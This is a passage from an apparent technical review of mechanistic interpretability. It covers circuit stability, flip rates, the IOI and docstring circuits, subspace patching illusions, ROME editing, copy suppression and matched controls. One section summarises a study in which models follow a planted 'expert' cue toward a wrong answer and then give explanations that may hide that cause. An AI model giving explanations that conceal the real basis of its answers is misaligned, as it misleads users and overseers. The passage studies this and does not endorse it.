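When Sheng and Fu listed the ten most important heads in each model's circuits, the lists had an average overlap of 0.67 on proofs that both models got right. But many of the 1,024 heads had equal scores, and the procedure broke ties by head number, so it tended to fill both lists with the same low-numbered heads. When they broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03. Comparing groups of connections instead of heads gave an overlap of 0.16, about the same as a random baseline.

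High agreement between extractions can also be uninformative, because random selections may agree almost as much. Repeated extractions from a single model had overlaps of 0.78 to 0.80 in their groups of connections, but in the sparse model, random selections of the same size had overlaps of 0.75 to 0.77.

The answer also depends on what the researcher extracts. Sheng and Fu extracted three objects from the same models: a compact circuit that preserves the prediction, a wider graph that includes the parts feeding it, and the smallest graph they found that kept the model's loss within a chosen budget. Claims about relative size were more robust than claims about particular components. For each object, models from three training histories kept the same order of circuit size when the researchers repeated the extraction. The order also stayed the same for the two larger graphs when they represented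 each head's query and key inputs separately, but it changed for the third object when they relaxed the loss budget from 0.04 to 0.08. These results come from one synthetic task. Sheng and Fu recommend reporting the object, the extraction rule and threshold, the tie-breaking method, the random baseline and the level at which circuits are compared.

### How far the published statement moves

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked how often two competent analysts would describe the same model differently. The study used GPT-2 small on the IOI task and combined the options for seven choices an analyst has to make, including the search objective, the ablation, the metric and the size threshold. Every option came from published code. One search objective crashed on every run, which left 15,840 combinations.

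A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, saying whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed. The flip rate is the probability that two randomly chosen analyses give different statements. If $N$ analyses produce statements of several kinds, and $n_c$ of them produce statement $c$, it is

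$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Suppose five of ten analyses produce one statement, three produce a second and two produce a third. Of the 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs of analyses, 5 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 28 agree. The flip rate, which is the share of pairs that disagree, is 1 − 28/90 = 0.69, even though half of the analyses produce the same statement.

Mahale's flip rate was 73.2%. The most common conclusion, in 41% of the analyses, was that the behaviour came from a distributed circuit in early layers. The next most common, in 28%, was that it came from a sparse circuit in late layers. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges. No single choice explained the disagreement. Fixing the metric reduced the flip rate the most, but only to 59.4%.

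Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. Circuits ranged from 10 edges to 10,000, and a circuit with a third of the model's edges will naturally get a different description from one with ten. Among circuits of equal size, the flip rate was 27.5% for real circuits and 42.3% for random ones. Across all sizes, real circuits looked less stable than random sets of edges matched to them in size, which had a flip rate of 67.7%. This comparison is misleading because a random set of 1,000 or more edges touches every component in the model and so always produces the same statement.

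Mahale then removed size from the statement, leaving only the layers, and again compared circuits of equal size. The flip rate was 27.1%. This residual is the most useful number in the study, because neither the size of the circuits nor the way the program describes size can explain it. But it is an average, and the rate varied widely with size. No pairs of circuits with 5,000 edges or more disagreed, while between 34% and 58% of pairs did at each smaller size.

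All of these figures warrant caution, partly because they come from a single-author preprint on one model and one task. Mahale planned a replication on Pythia-160m but had not run it when the paper appeared. Mahale fixed the analysis before the main run, which makes the result more credible, but only 7,561 of the 15,840 combinations produced a circuit, and just over half of those came from a single metric. Some settings also measure different things. A circuit chosen because removing it harms the model's performance may not be able to do the task alone, so two analysts who disagree may be answering different questions.

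### One mechanism or several

Makou and colleagues conclude that a search samples from a set of interchangeable subgraphs. If they are right, Mahale's flip rate mostly measures which subgraph each analyst happened to draw. Mahale replies that the IOI circuits are not interchangeable, because they get different prompts right. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of prompts, while circuits with the same accuracy but unrelated errors would have agreed on about 59.7%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

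This is weaker evidence for different mechanisms than Mahale suggests. The smallest circuits, which had ten edges, made up a third of the total and had an accuracy of only 51%. If accuracy means how often a circuit ranks the right name above the other, these circuits were close to chance, and two circuits performing at chance will disagree whatever mechanism they came from. However, errors were also almost unrelated among the largest circuits, which were right on about 95% of prompts.

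The circuits of Makou and colleagues also seem to agree about as often as they would if their errors were unrelated. They report that in the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts, and average accuracy on a circuit's own band was between 88% and 96%. Two circuits with 88% accuracy and unrelated errors would agree on 0.88² + 0.12² = 79% of prompts, and two with 96% accuracy would agree on 92%.

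Two circuits whose errors are unrelated may be separate mechanisms, or they may be incomplete samples of one mechanism that fail on different prompts because each lacks different minor parts. The two studies' results can both be right, since they also chose their circuits differently. Makou and colleagues used one search method and one ablation, and nearly all of their circuits worked well. Mahale varied both and included many circuits that worked badly.

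A better test would be to remove several circuits separately and together. If a model has two complete and independent mechanisms, removing one should leave the other working. Existing results show little sign of such independence. In the copying task, removing any one circuit destroyed the behaviour. In the IOI experiment of Chen and colleagues, removing the first circuit left accuracy at 46%, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained. The second circuit therefore does not act as an independent backup in the intact model. However, Chen and colleagues' search favoured circuits whose removal does damage, so it may have missed backups. Makou and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not ruled out independent pathways.

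For simple copying, the evidence favours one mechanism with many workable subgraphs. For IOI it is unsettled. What a researcher can still claim depends on which reading is right:

| Claim | If circuits are samples of one mechanism | If circuits differ in function |
|---|---|---|
| This subgraph does the task under this ablation | Holds | Holds |
| Changing this head changes the answer on these prompts | Holds | Holds |
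| Edges found in most extractions belong to the mechanism | Plausible, especially if other search methods find them too | Holds only for that search method and its settings |
| Another circuit with the same score can stand in for this one | Holds for prompts on which someone has tested transfer | Fails |
| A head outside the circuit plays no part in the task | Fails | Fails |
| Two different circuits mean two mechanisms | Fails | Needs a transfer test or joint removal |

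Repeating the extraction is the easiest way to find out which edges are stable. Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three extractions, or at least five for models with a billion or more parameters, and keeping the edges that appear in most of them. Repeating one method can't reveal that method's bias, though, so an edge that ACDC finds every time might still be missing from circuits found by other methods.

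## From showing that a component matters to saying what it computes

Even if every search method finds the same edge, that doesn't show what the components at its two ends do. Ablation can show that head 9.9 of GPT-2 small belongs to the IOI circuit, but not that it moves names. Mechanistic Validity requires three more kinds of evidence for that claim. The head's weights should fit the claimed function, the head should not do the same thing on inputs that don't call for it, and the label should lead to predictions that researchers can test separately. The Name Movers passed a weight check, which is evidence of the first kind. Wang and colleagues also proposed a weight check for the Duplicate Token heads but did not run it.

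Claims about a component's function tend to become stronger as people repeat them. The site describes a typical three-step progression, using the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of description. A patching experiment produces only a list of heads, which is a result about the model's parts. The researchers then name the heads after their apparent function, which is a claim about a procedure. A few sentences later, they write that the model "computes indirect object identification", which is a claim about the problem the procedure solves.

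### Computing a signal and passing it on

A toy model checks whether two names match. Information can flow only from the prompt to component A, then to component B, then to the output. In one version, A compares the names and B passes on the result. In the other, A passes on both names and B compares them.

Patching can't distinguish these versions. If we replace the output of A or B with its output from another prompt, the model gives the answer to that other prompt in both versions. Path patching the connection from A to B shows that a signal travels along it, but not whether the signal is a verdict or a pair of names. Causal scrubbing would swap A's output between two prompts that both contain a matching pair, which also leaves the final answer unchanged in both versions.

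We can tell the versions apart by looking at A's output, which should be the same for "Mary, Mary" and "John, John" if A has compared the names, but different if A only passes them on. We could also replace just the part of A's output that encodes the second name. This would turn a match into a mismatch if B does the comparing, but no such part exists if A has already done it. In a real model, researchers have to find that part first, and they can get it wrong.

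### The docstring circuit

*A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* (Heimersheim and Janiak, 2023) studies a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. Suppose a function takes the arguments `load`, `size`, `files` and `last`, and its docstring describes them one per line. After reading the lines for `load` and `size`, the model should predict `files`. On prompts like this, it predicts the correct argument about 75% of the time.

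Heimersheim and Janiak list three procedures that would work. The model could find the last documented name in the definition and take the name after it, which they call "docstring induction". It could count lines and, on the third line, take the third argument. Or it could rule out names that have already appeared twice and prefer the earliest of the rest. All three give the same answer on the original prompts, so Heimersheim and Janiak added extra arguments to the definition. The table shows the results with one extra argument, `path`, at the front.

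| Procedure | Original definition | With `path` in front |
|---|---|---|
| Match the last documented name, take the next | `files` | `files` |
| Count lines | `files` | `size` |
| Rule out repeated names, prefer the earliest | `files` | `path` |

On their altered prompts, the model still chose the right name 56% of the time, compared with 17% by chance, so it can do the task by matching names. They then looked for the circuit on these prompts, where neither of the other procedures would help.

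The paper reports that head 1.4 carries information about the last documented name to the position where the model has to answer. Heads 1.4 and 2.0 carry information about the same name to the argument that follows it in the definition. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 use the match to find this argument and copy it. Accuracy was 42% when all but eight of the model's heads were resampled, and leaving three more heads intact raised it to 58%.

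Mechanistic Validity is therefore wrong to say that nobody has tried prompts that separate "variable binding" (tracking which name belongs to which argument) from copying by position. The site also wrongly places the circuit in GPT-2 small.

The altered prompts rule out line counting as the whole explanation, but they don't show that the model never counts lines. Heimersheim and Janiak are "quite certain" that it uses both line counting and docstring induction to some degree. The drop from 75% to 56% fits that view, although a longer definition could also make the task harder for a model that only matches names. The results also don't establish variable binding in any rich sense. Docstring induction only requires that `files` follows `size` in an earlier list, and it might work just as well on two lists unrelated to any function.

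Later papers have mostly used the circuit to test other methods. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) compared the circuit it found automatically with the original eight heads, and *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tested the circuit's edges. Both papers tested which parts matter, not which procedure those parts carry out. Nobody seems to have measured how much each procedure contributes on the original prompts.

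Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, ran that kind of test on a similar task in nine larger models. In one example, the model reads that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and has to say what Tim loves. They replace the residual stream at the last token with its value from another prompt, in which Ann is second in the list and loves pie, and the question is about Ann. The model should answer "jam" if the patched signal means "second in the list", "ale" if it means "whatever goes with Ann", and "pie" if it points directly to the word "pie". An answer of "tea" would mean that the patch had no effect.

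All three signals mattered. In longer lists, with 20 groups of three items instead of pairs, position determined the answer near the beginning and end but accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour in the middle, where the models relied mainly on the other two signals. A causal model that combined the three signals reached 95% agreement with the language models' predictions. It may therefore also be wrong to ask whether the docstring circuit uses binding or position, since it could use a mixture that changes with the length of the argument list.

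One label can also fail to describe everything a head does. Head 1.4 has two functions in the docstring circuit. It works like an induction head when the current token is `param` and like a previous-token head at a comma in the definition.

### Two explanations of group multiplication

Researchers can also disagree about what a network computes when it is small enough to examine completely. One such network has a single hidden layer and combines two permutations, or rearrangements, of a list of five items. It has to name the one permutation that has the same effect as doing the first and then the second. Five items have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 possible pairs.

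*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai et al., 2023) claimed that the network multiplies matrices. Each permutation can be represented by a matrix, and multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for the combined permutation. On this account, the network stores the matrices in its input weights, multiplies them in its hidden layer, and converts the product back into a permutation. The paper offered four lines of evidence.

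In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on the same task and reached a different conclusion. They found that almost every neuron's inputs took only a few distinct values. Each value corresponded to a coset, a set of permutations that have something in common, such as all those that move item 5 to place 1. They proposed that the neurons test which cosets the answer belongs to.

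One of their idealised neurons shows how this could work. Suppose the right-hand permutation, which acts first, moves item 5 to place $j$, and the left-hand permutation moves whatever is in place $k$ to place 1. The neuron adds one number from each input:

$$(6 - 2k) + (2j - 6) = 2(j - k)$$

The sum is zero exactly when $j = k$, meaning the combined permutation moves item 5 to place 1. The neuron outputs only positive sums, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to detect negative ones. If either neuron is active, item 5 does not end up in place 1. Neurons for all 25 combinations of item and place would identify the answer.

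Stander and colleagues tested their account with causal experiments and believed they had completely reverse-engineered the network. They also wrote that even in such a simple setting it is "incredibly difficult" to be confident about one's conclusions.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both papers had missed. In one case, the matrices act on five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and each permutation's matrix rearranges these vectors. A neuron's input weight for a permutation is how far along a fixed direction one of these vectors lands. The weight can therefore take only five values, and all the permutations that send the vector to the same place share a value. Chughtai and colleagues had seen the matrices, and Stander and colleagues had seen the cosets, which are the sets of permutations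 that share a value.

To test this explanation, Wu and colleagues turned it into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a given network. The program builds an idealised network from the explanation and calculates the margin by which the right answer outscores the others. It then checks whether the real network's deviations from the ideal are too small to overcome that margin. The proven minimum has to hold even if the explanation is wrong, so a bad explanation makes it lower but not false. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs would give the exact accuracy without any explanation, so the explanation is useful only if the proof is quicker.

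For permutations of five items, the proof ran three times faster than trying every pair, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the trained networks. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. This is good evidence that the new explanation is more complete, though someone might find a better way to turn the old ones into a proof. The guarantee was weaker for the other 55% of networks, so either the explanation or the proof is missing something for them.

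### Effects through dormant directions

Researchers can patch one direction in a component's activations instead of the whole component. This should show more precisely what information the component carries. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and colleagues argued that such a patch can change the model's answer as predicted even if the intact model doesn't use that direction to produce its answer.

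A small example is enough to show the problem. Let $x$ be 1 if the right name is Mary and −1 if it is John. A layer has the activation $h = (x, 0, x)$, and the model's output is

$$y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The first coordinate contains the answer, but nothing reads it. The second can affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. The third is the one the model uses. The table shows the result of patching from a John prompt into a Mary prompt.

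| Part replaced | Activation afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First coordinate | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second coordinate | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third coordinate | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0) | (0, −1, 1) | −1 |

The last row is surprising because adding only the part of the difference along (1, 1, 0) switches the output completely from Mary to John. The two prompts' activations differ by (−2, 0, −2), and the part along (1, 1, 0) is (−1, −1, 0). Adding it transfers some of the difference in the first coordinate to the second, where it affects the output. A researcher who saw only the outputs might conclude that the model represents the answer along (1, 1, 0), but the third coordinate still contains the signal for Mary.

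Makelov and colleagues reported such effects in the IOI task and in factual recall. For IOI, they found a direction in an MLP layer that changed the answer when patched, but the effect mostly disappeared once they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights discard. They also gave a successful example, in which they used earlier work on the IOI circuit to decide where to look. They concluded that subspace patching can work but needs additional evidence. Lamsiyah and colleagues reached the same conclusion about sparse autoencoder features, since an edit can succeed through a route that the model didn't use before the intervention.

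*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) argues that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it. It attributes the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

The toy example shows that a definition based on splitting a direction into parts can cause trouble, because the test's result depends on the split. We could split (1, 1, 0) into a multiple of (0, 2, 1), the direction the output reads, and a remainder the output ignores. Patching along (0, 2, 1) alone switches the output to −1, so the effect would seem to survive the removal of the useless part. It also helps to check whether a patch creates values that the model never produces itself. Patching along (1, 1, 0) sets the second coordinate to −1,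 although that coordinate is zero on every ordinary prompt.

The two groups agree that a patch can be misleading, since the arithmetic is simple. They disagree about how often this happens in trained models and which test detects it. For now, a successful subspace patch supports the claim that the direction can control the answer, but a separate test is needed to show that the model normally uses it.

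### Locating a fact and editing it

Similar doubts apply to claims about where a model stores facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a form of denoising they called causal tracing. They gave GPT-2 XL a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle", and added noise to the encoding of "Space Needle" so the model could no longer answer. They then restored the clean activation at one layer and token at a time to see which restorations brought the answer back.

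Restoring MLP outputs in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, had a large average effect, peaking at 6.6 percentage points of probability, compared with 1.6 for attention at the same token. Meng and colleagues concluded that these MLP layers store facts about the subject. As further support, they developed an editing method called ROME, which makes a small change to one MLP layer's weights. After one such edit, the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even when the researchers rephrased the question.

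The tracing result could also occur if the restored activation contains information about the subject that other parts of the model later turn into "Seattle". In that case, the layer would pass information on without storing the fact in its weights. The successful edits don't rule this out, because changing the layer's weights might override a fact stored elsewhere.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the connection between the two results in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing should work best at the layers where that fact has a large tracing effect. They compared tracing effect with edit success fact by fact in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and found almost no relationship. Edits could succeed at layers where tracing gave no reason to expect the fact to be stored. The choice of layer predicted success far better than the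 tracing effect at that layer. In one of several variants of the editing task, the tracing effect was related to success, but the choice of layer was still a much better predictor.

This removes successful editing as evidence for the storage claim, but it doesn't refute the tracing experiment, which may have correctly measured the effect of restoring activations. As Mechanistic Validity comments on this case, "A tool can work for the wrong reasons." Makelov and colleagues suggest a reason for the mismatch. They showed that small weight edits of the kind ROME makes are closely related to subspace patches, so an edit could also work through a normally dormant direction.

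To show that a layer stores a fact, researchers would need evidence about its original weights. For example, they could show that these weights turn a representation of the Space Needle into one of Seattle, and that this conversion accounts for the model's answer.

### Copy suppression on general text

The Negative Name Movers were named for their behavior on a single task, where they lower the logit of the name they attend to. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues proposed a more general function for one of them, head 10.7. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model may predict "love" again because it has just appeared. Head 10.7 then attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which helps the model predict "war". According to the paper, suppressing such copies is the head's main role across the model's whole training distribution.

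Part of the evidence comes from the weights. The researchers calculated which tokens the head suppresses when it attends to a given token. For about 85% of the vocabulary, the token itself was among the ten that the head suppressed most.

They then tested the claim on ordinary web text by deleting everything from the head's output except copy suppression. They kept the head's response to earlier tokens that the model was already inclined to predict, and only the part of that response that lowered those tokens' logits. If the description is complete, this should hardly change the model's predictions. They measured the share of the head's effect that the description explains as

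$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{only copy suppression}}}{D_{\text{head ablated}}}$$

where $D$ is the average distance between the changed predictions and the original ones. The result was 76.9%. If ablating the head moved the predictions by 0.100, for instance, keeping only copy suppression would move them by about 0.023.

This figure is a share of the head's total effect, but Mechanistic Validity treats it as a share of cases and concludes that copy suppression is not the operating mechanism in the other 23.1%. The unexplained 23.1% could be spread evenly across all the text or come from a few passages where the head does something quite different. The average doesn't distinguish these possibilities, so it would help to know how the unexplained effect is distributed.

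If head 10.7 suppresses names that earlier heads have promoted (copy suppression), ablating the Name Movers should leave it with less to suppress, which would partly offset their loss. McDougall and colleagues found that copy suppression explained 39% of this kind of self-repair on a narrow task. Copy suppression therefore partly explains behavior that the label "Negative Name Mover" only describes.

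This is much stronger evidence for a head's function than exists for most heads. It combines an analysis of the weights, a test on general text and a prediction about a different experiment. But it covers only one head in GPT-2 small, and the percentage depends on the chosen ablation and distance measure.

### Controls matched to the claim

A random set of heads is a suitable control for the claim that a circuit matters, but it can't test a claim about what a head does, because a random head differs from the chosen one in many ways besides the function claimed for it. The September 2026 paper *What Would Falsify It?* proposes controls that remove the specific variable in the claim and keep the rest of the experiment as similar as possible.

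The paper investigated whether models, when explaining an answer, reuse what caused them to give that answer. The models answered multiple-choice questions that contained an added sentence in which a "domain expert" endorsed a wrong option. In the three main models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models then had to explain their choice, and the paper examined whether the cue's identity affected the computation behind the explanation.

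| Apparently favourable result | Rival explanation | Matched control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components account for most of the effect | These components matter for producing any text | Components from the same layers, of the same kind and with similar general importance |
| Activations copied from the answer to the explanation change it | Any foreign activation would change it | Activations from a prompt with a different cue |
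| A direction predicts the cue and changes the explanation when edited | Any direction fitted in this way would change it | A direction fitted after scrambling the cue labels |

The evidence for the claim is then only the excess over the control:

$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(\text{intervention}) - \Delta(\text{matched control})$$

A change in output after copying activations does not by itself show that the copy transferred information about the cue. In one model, copying activations from the true cue changed the measured output by 0.194, but copying them from a different cue changed it by 0.189. After a correction for differences in prompt length, the part of the effect that depended on the cue was −0.0017, with an interval that included zero.

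The test of directions shows that a result can depend on the choice of control. In Llama-3.2-3B, a direction predicted the cue very accurately, and removing it had a larger effect than removing a random direction with similar geometry. But a direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The paper required this control to account for less than half of the effect, allowing for statistical error, so the result failed. The effect was also tiny, about 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue.

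A matched control can still differ in the size of the edit, because two directions of equal length can remove very different amounts from an activation. The paper therefore also measured the size of each edit. In the one result that passed, the edit for the cue direction was about three times as large as the edit for the scrambled control, which could itself explain the larger effect.

We can design similar controls for function labels. Suppose the claim is that head 9.9 moves names, and the evidence is that patching it from a prompt whose answer is "Mary" into one whose answer is "John" shifts the logit difference toward "Mary". Any foreign activation might cause the same shift by lowering John's logit. To test this, researchers could patch from a prompt whose answer is "Anna" and check whether Anna's logit rises. If it does, the head's output depends on which name it read.

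That result would still fit a head that copies words of every kind. To check, researchers can test the head on prompts with the same structure in which the model has to retrieve a colour or an object. If the head copies those equally well, "moves names" is too narrow a label. Similarly, if researchers claim that a direction in the S-Inhibition heads' output carries the position of the repeated name, they should compare the effect of edits along it with the effect of same-sized edits along a direction fitted to scrambled positions.

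*What Would Falsify It?* treats passing a control as necessary but not sufficient for the causal claim, and failing means only that the claim is "not established". The same should apply to function labels. If head 9.9 failed the test with "Anna", it might still move names in a form that this patch didn't reach. But until the head passes, researchers should describe it by its measured effect on the logits.

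## Which prompts and which models the claim covers

A head's measured effect on the logits is an average over the prompts that the researcher ran. Suppose patching a set of heads recovers 95% of the logit difference on average. It may recover 95% on every prompt, or it may recover everything on 90% of prompts and only half on the other 10%:

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.95$$

In the second case, the heads lack something that matters on a tenth of the prompts, perhaps those that mention a particular object. The average also depends on how common such prompts are. If they made up half of the set, the same heads would score 75%.

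If no prompt can score above 100%, a mean of 95% means that at most 10% of prompts can score 50% or lower, so the example is the worst case under that limit. Faithfulness scores can exceed 100%, so many more prompts could score that low with the same mean.

Researchers also have to decide whether to include prompts that the model gets wrong. GPT-2 small gets about a fifth of IOI prompts wrong, by the count in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*. Leaving these prompts out limits the claim to prompts the model gets right.

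### Prompts that should break the algorithm

The algorithm Wang and colleagues described discards the name that occurs twice, so it can't choose between them when both names occur twice. They tested such prompts on the full model but not on their circuit. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested both the model and the circuit. Their DoubleIO prompts add "Mary was happy" before John gives someone a drink, so each name occurs twice. Their TripleIO prompts add another sentence about Mary, so Mary, the right answer, occurs three times and John twice. They used 200 prompts of each kind.

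| Prompts | Full model's logit difference | Original circuit | Extended circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 (90% of the model's) | – |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 (129%) | 1.62 (77%) |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 (259%) | 0.97 (79%) |

The model still favoured the right name on the new prompts, though by a smaller margin. Nainani and colleagues say it did so about 89% of the time on DoubleIO, but that figure seems to be the average logit difference converted into a probability, not the share of prompts it got right. Surprisingly, the original circuit did much better than the model it is meant to explain.

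The ablation caused this. In the original circuit, the second "John" is the only word with a path to the last token through the Duplicate Token and Induction heads. To test the circuit, the researchers replaced the signals on all other paths with averages. In the full model, "Mary" also registers as a repeated name, and S-Inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the two repeats. In the isolated circuit, it attends more than twice as much to "John" as to "Mary". So the ablation determines which name the circuit suppresses. Nainani and colleagues call this S2 Hacking, after the label for the subject's second appearance. Ordinary IOI prompts can't reveal it because they repeat only one name.

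They then repeated path patching on the new prompts. The same 26 heads mattered, and no other head had a large enough effect to be included. They added 10 edges for DoubleIO and 20 for TripleIO to the original 110 so that the repeats of "Mary" could also reach the heads. The table shows these extended circuits.

These results are evidence that the 26 heads in the IOI circuit take part in the task on prompts outside the original templates. They also show that "discard the repeated name" can't be the whole algorithm, since the model somehow chooses between two repeated names. Nainani and colleagues only partly explain how. They suggest that head 2.2 helps to make the choice, because it attends mostly to whichever name came first and the model does better when the right name comes first. The main evidence for the head's role is its attention pattern.

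### The worst prompts within the original templates

A circuit can also fail on prompts of the kind that researchers used to find it. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for such failures in the IOI, docstring and Greater-Than circuits. They compared the probabilities that the full model and the circuit give to every possible next token, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

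$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M \parallel C) = \sum_t M(t)\,\log\frac{M(t)}{C(t)}$$

Here $M(t)$ and $C(t)$ are the probabilities that the model and the circuit assign to token $t$. The divergence is zero if the two are equal for every token. If the model were certain of "Mary" and the circuit gave "Mary" a probability of 1%, the divergence would be log 100, or about 4.6.

For each circuit, they combined 1,000 task prompts with 1,000 corrupted prompts and resampled everything outside the circuit from the corrupted prompt in each pair. In the main test, any corrupted prompt could go with any task prompt. A second test used another million pairs, matched as in the original datasets. For IOI, the two prompts in each of these pairs shared a place and an object.

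| Circuit | Matched pairs: mean | Matched pairs: 99th percentile | Any pair: mean | Any pair: 99th percentile | Any pair: highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 2.49 | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 4.57 | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

Wang and colleagues made a claim about the choice between two names, but the divergence covers every token. A high divergence on an unmatched IOI pair is therefore not always evidence against their claim. In most of the ten worst unmatched pairs, the circuit's top prediction was "them", but in two it was still the right name.

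The matched pairs are harder to dismiss because in each of the ten worst, the model's top prediction was the right name and the circuit's was the wrong one. For example, when Jacob gives a necklace and the only other person present is Stephen, the model predicts "Stephen" and the circuit predicts "Jacob". In three of the ten, the corrupted prompt happened to contain the wrong name too, which may have contributed to the error, but this doesn't explain the other seven.

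Among the unmatched pairs, the circuit did especially badly on prompts about a kiss or a necklace, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that some components outside the circuit become active only in romantic contexts. Gender may also be involved. In each of the ten worst unmatched pairs, the right answer was a name usually given to women, while the wrong name and every name in the corrupted prompt were usually given to men. But these ten pairs reuse a few prompts, so the pattern could be a coincidence.

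The Greater-Than circuit reproduced the model's behavior better. Even on its ten worst unmatched pairs, its top prediction was the same as the model's. The divergence was highest for years late in a century, such as 1694, which leave few valid answers.

A sample can put an upper limit on a percentile of the circuit's divergence, but it can't show how bad the worst possible prompt is. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that with 1,282 independent pairs, there is a 95% probability that the sample's 96th percentile is at least as high as the true 95th percentile. A researcher could then claim that the circuit's divergence is no higher than that sample value on at least 95% of pairs drawn in the same way. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's own million pairs are not independent, because 1,000 prompts are reused on each side, so they suggest treating the pairs as 1,000 samples.

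### Groups of prompts with different circuits

If a circuit fails on some prompts, it may be missing a few parts, or the model may handle those prompts with another mechanism. Franco, Rohr and Crovella (2026) report evidence of different mechanisms for IOI in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. Their method, ACC++, traces the signals that make each attention head attend where it does, and extracts a circuit from a single run on a single prompt. The IOI circuits formed distinct clusters, and heads received systematically different signals in each, which Franco and colleagues interpret as different ways of identifying the right name. Across several languages, the models reused components for IOI, but the signals were often specific to a language.

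If they are right, a head can belong to the IOI circuit on every prompt without having one fixed role. A single diagram with one label per head would then blend several mechanisms. The extraction involves no patching, so the clusters alone are not causal evidence. One could test them by moving a signal from a prompt in one cluster to a prompt in another and checking whether the answer changes as predicted. The result may not extend to other tasks. In simple copying, Makou and colleagues found signs that one mechanism handles both rare and common words. Li and Subramani measure consistency across examples in six tasks.

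The usual search methods can't detect such groups because they average each edge's score over all prompts before selecting edges. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed two tasks to show what can happen. One was addition, and the other was entity binding, where the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the object in one of them. The table gives the faithfulness of the circuits they found in Llama-3.1-8B, each with 5% of the model's edges.

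| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit could do the other task, but the circuit from the mixture did both. It shared 28% of its edges with both single-task circuits, 15% with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the entity-binding circuit, and 2% with neither. High faithfulness on a set of prompts is therefore not evidence that the model uses one mechanism for all of them.

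Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity, the syntax or the subject matter. IOI, for example, had versions with three people and versions with letters in place of names. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on comparable variants, in up to three models. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it was less faithful on another variant's prompts than that variant's own circuit was, and the difference was larger than sampling noise.

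| Task | Pairs that transferred both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only the seven pairs in the last column are good evidence for different mechanisms, because when transfer works only one way, one circuit may contain the other. Some failures may also be small, since any loss larger than the noise counts as one. Others are large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for retrieving the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 when the model had to retrieve the eighth.

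Comparing edges would not have been a good substitute for testing transfer. The median edge overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer either way.

Their remedy is to score every edge separately for each prompt, group prompts with similar scores, and search for one circuit per group. Researchers decide what each group has in common only afterwards, by inspecting its prompts or circuit. On a mixture of IOI and repeated sequences in GPT-2 small, the method produced seven groups, none of which contained prompts from both tasks.

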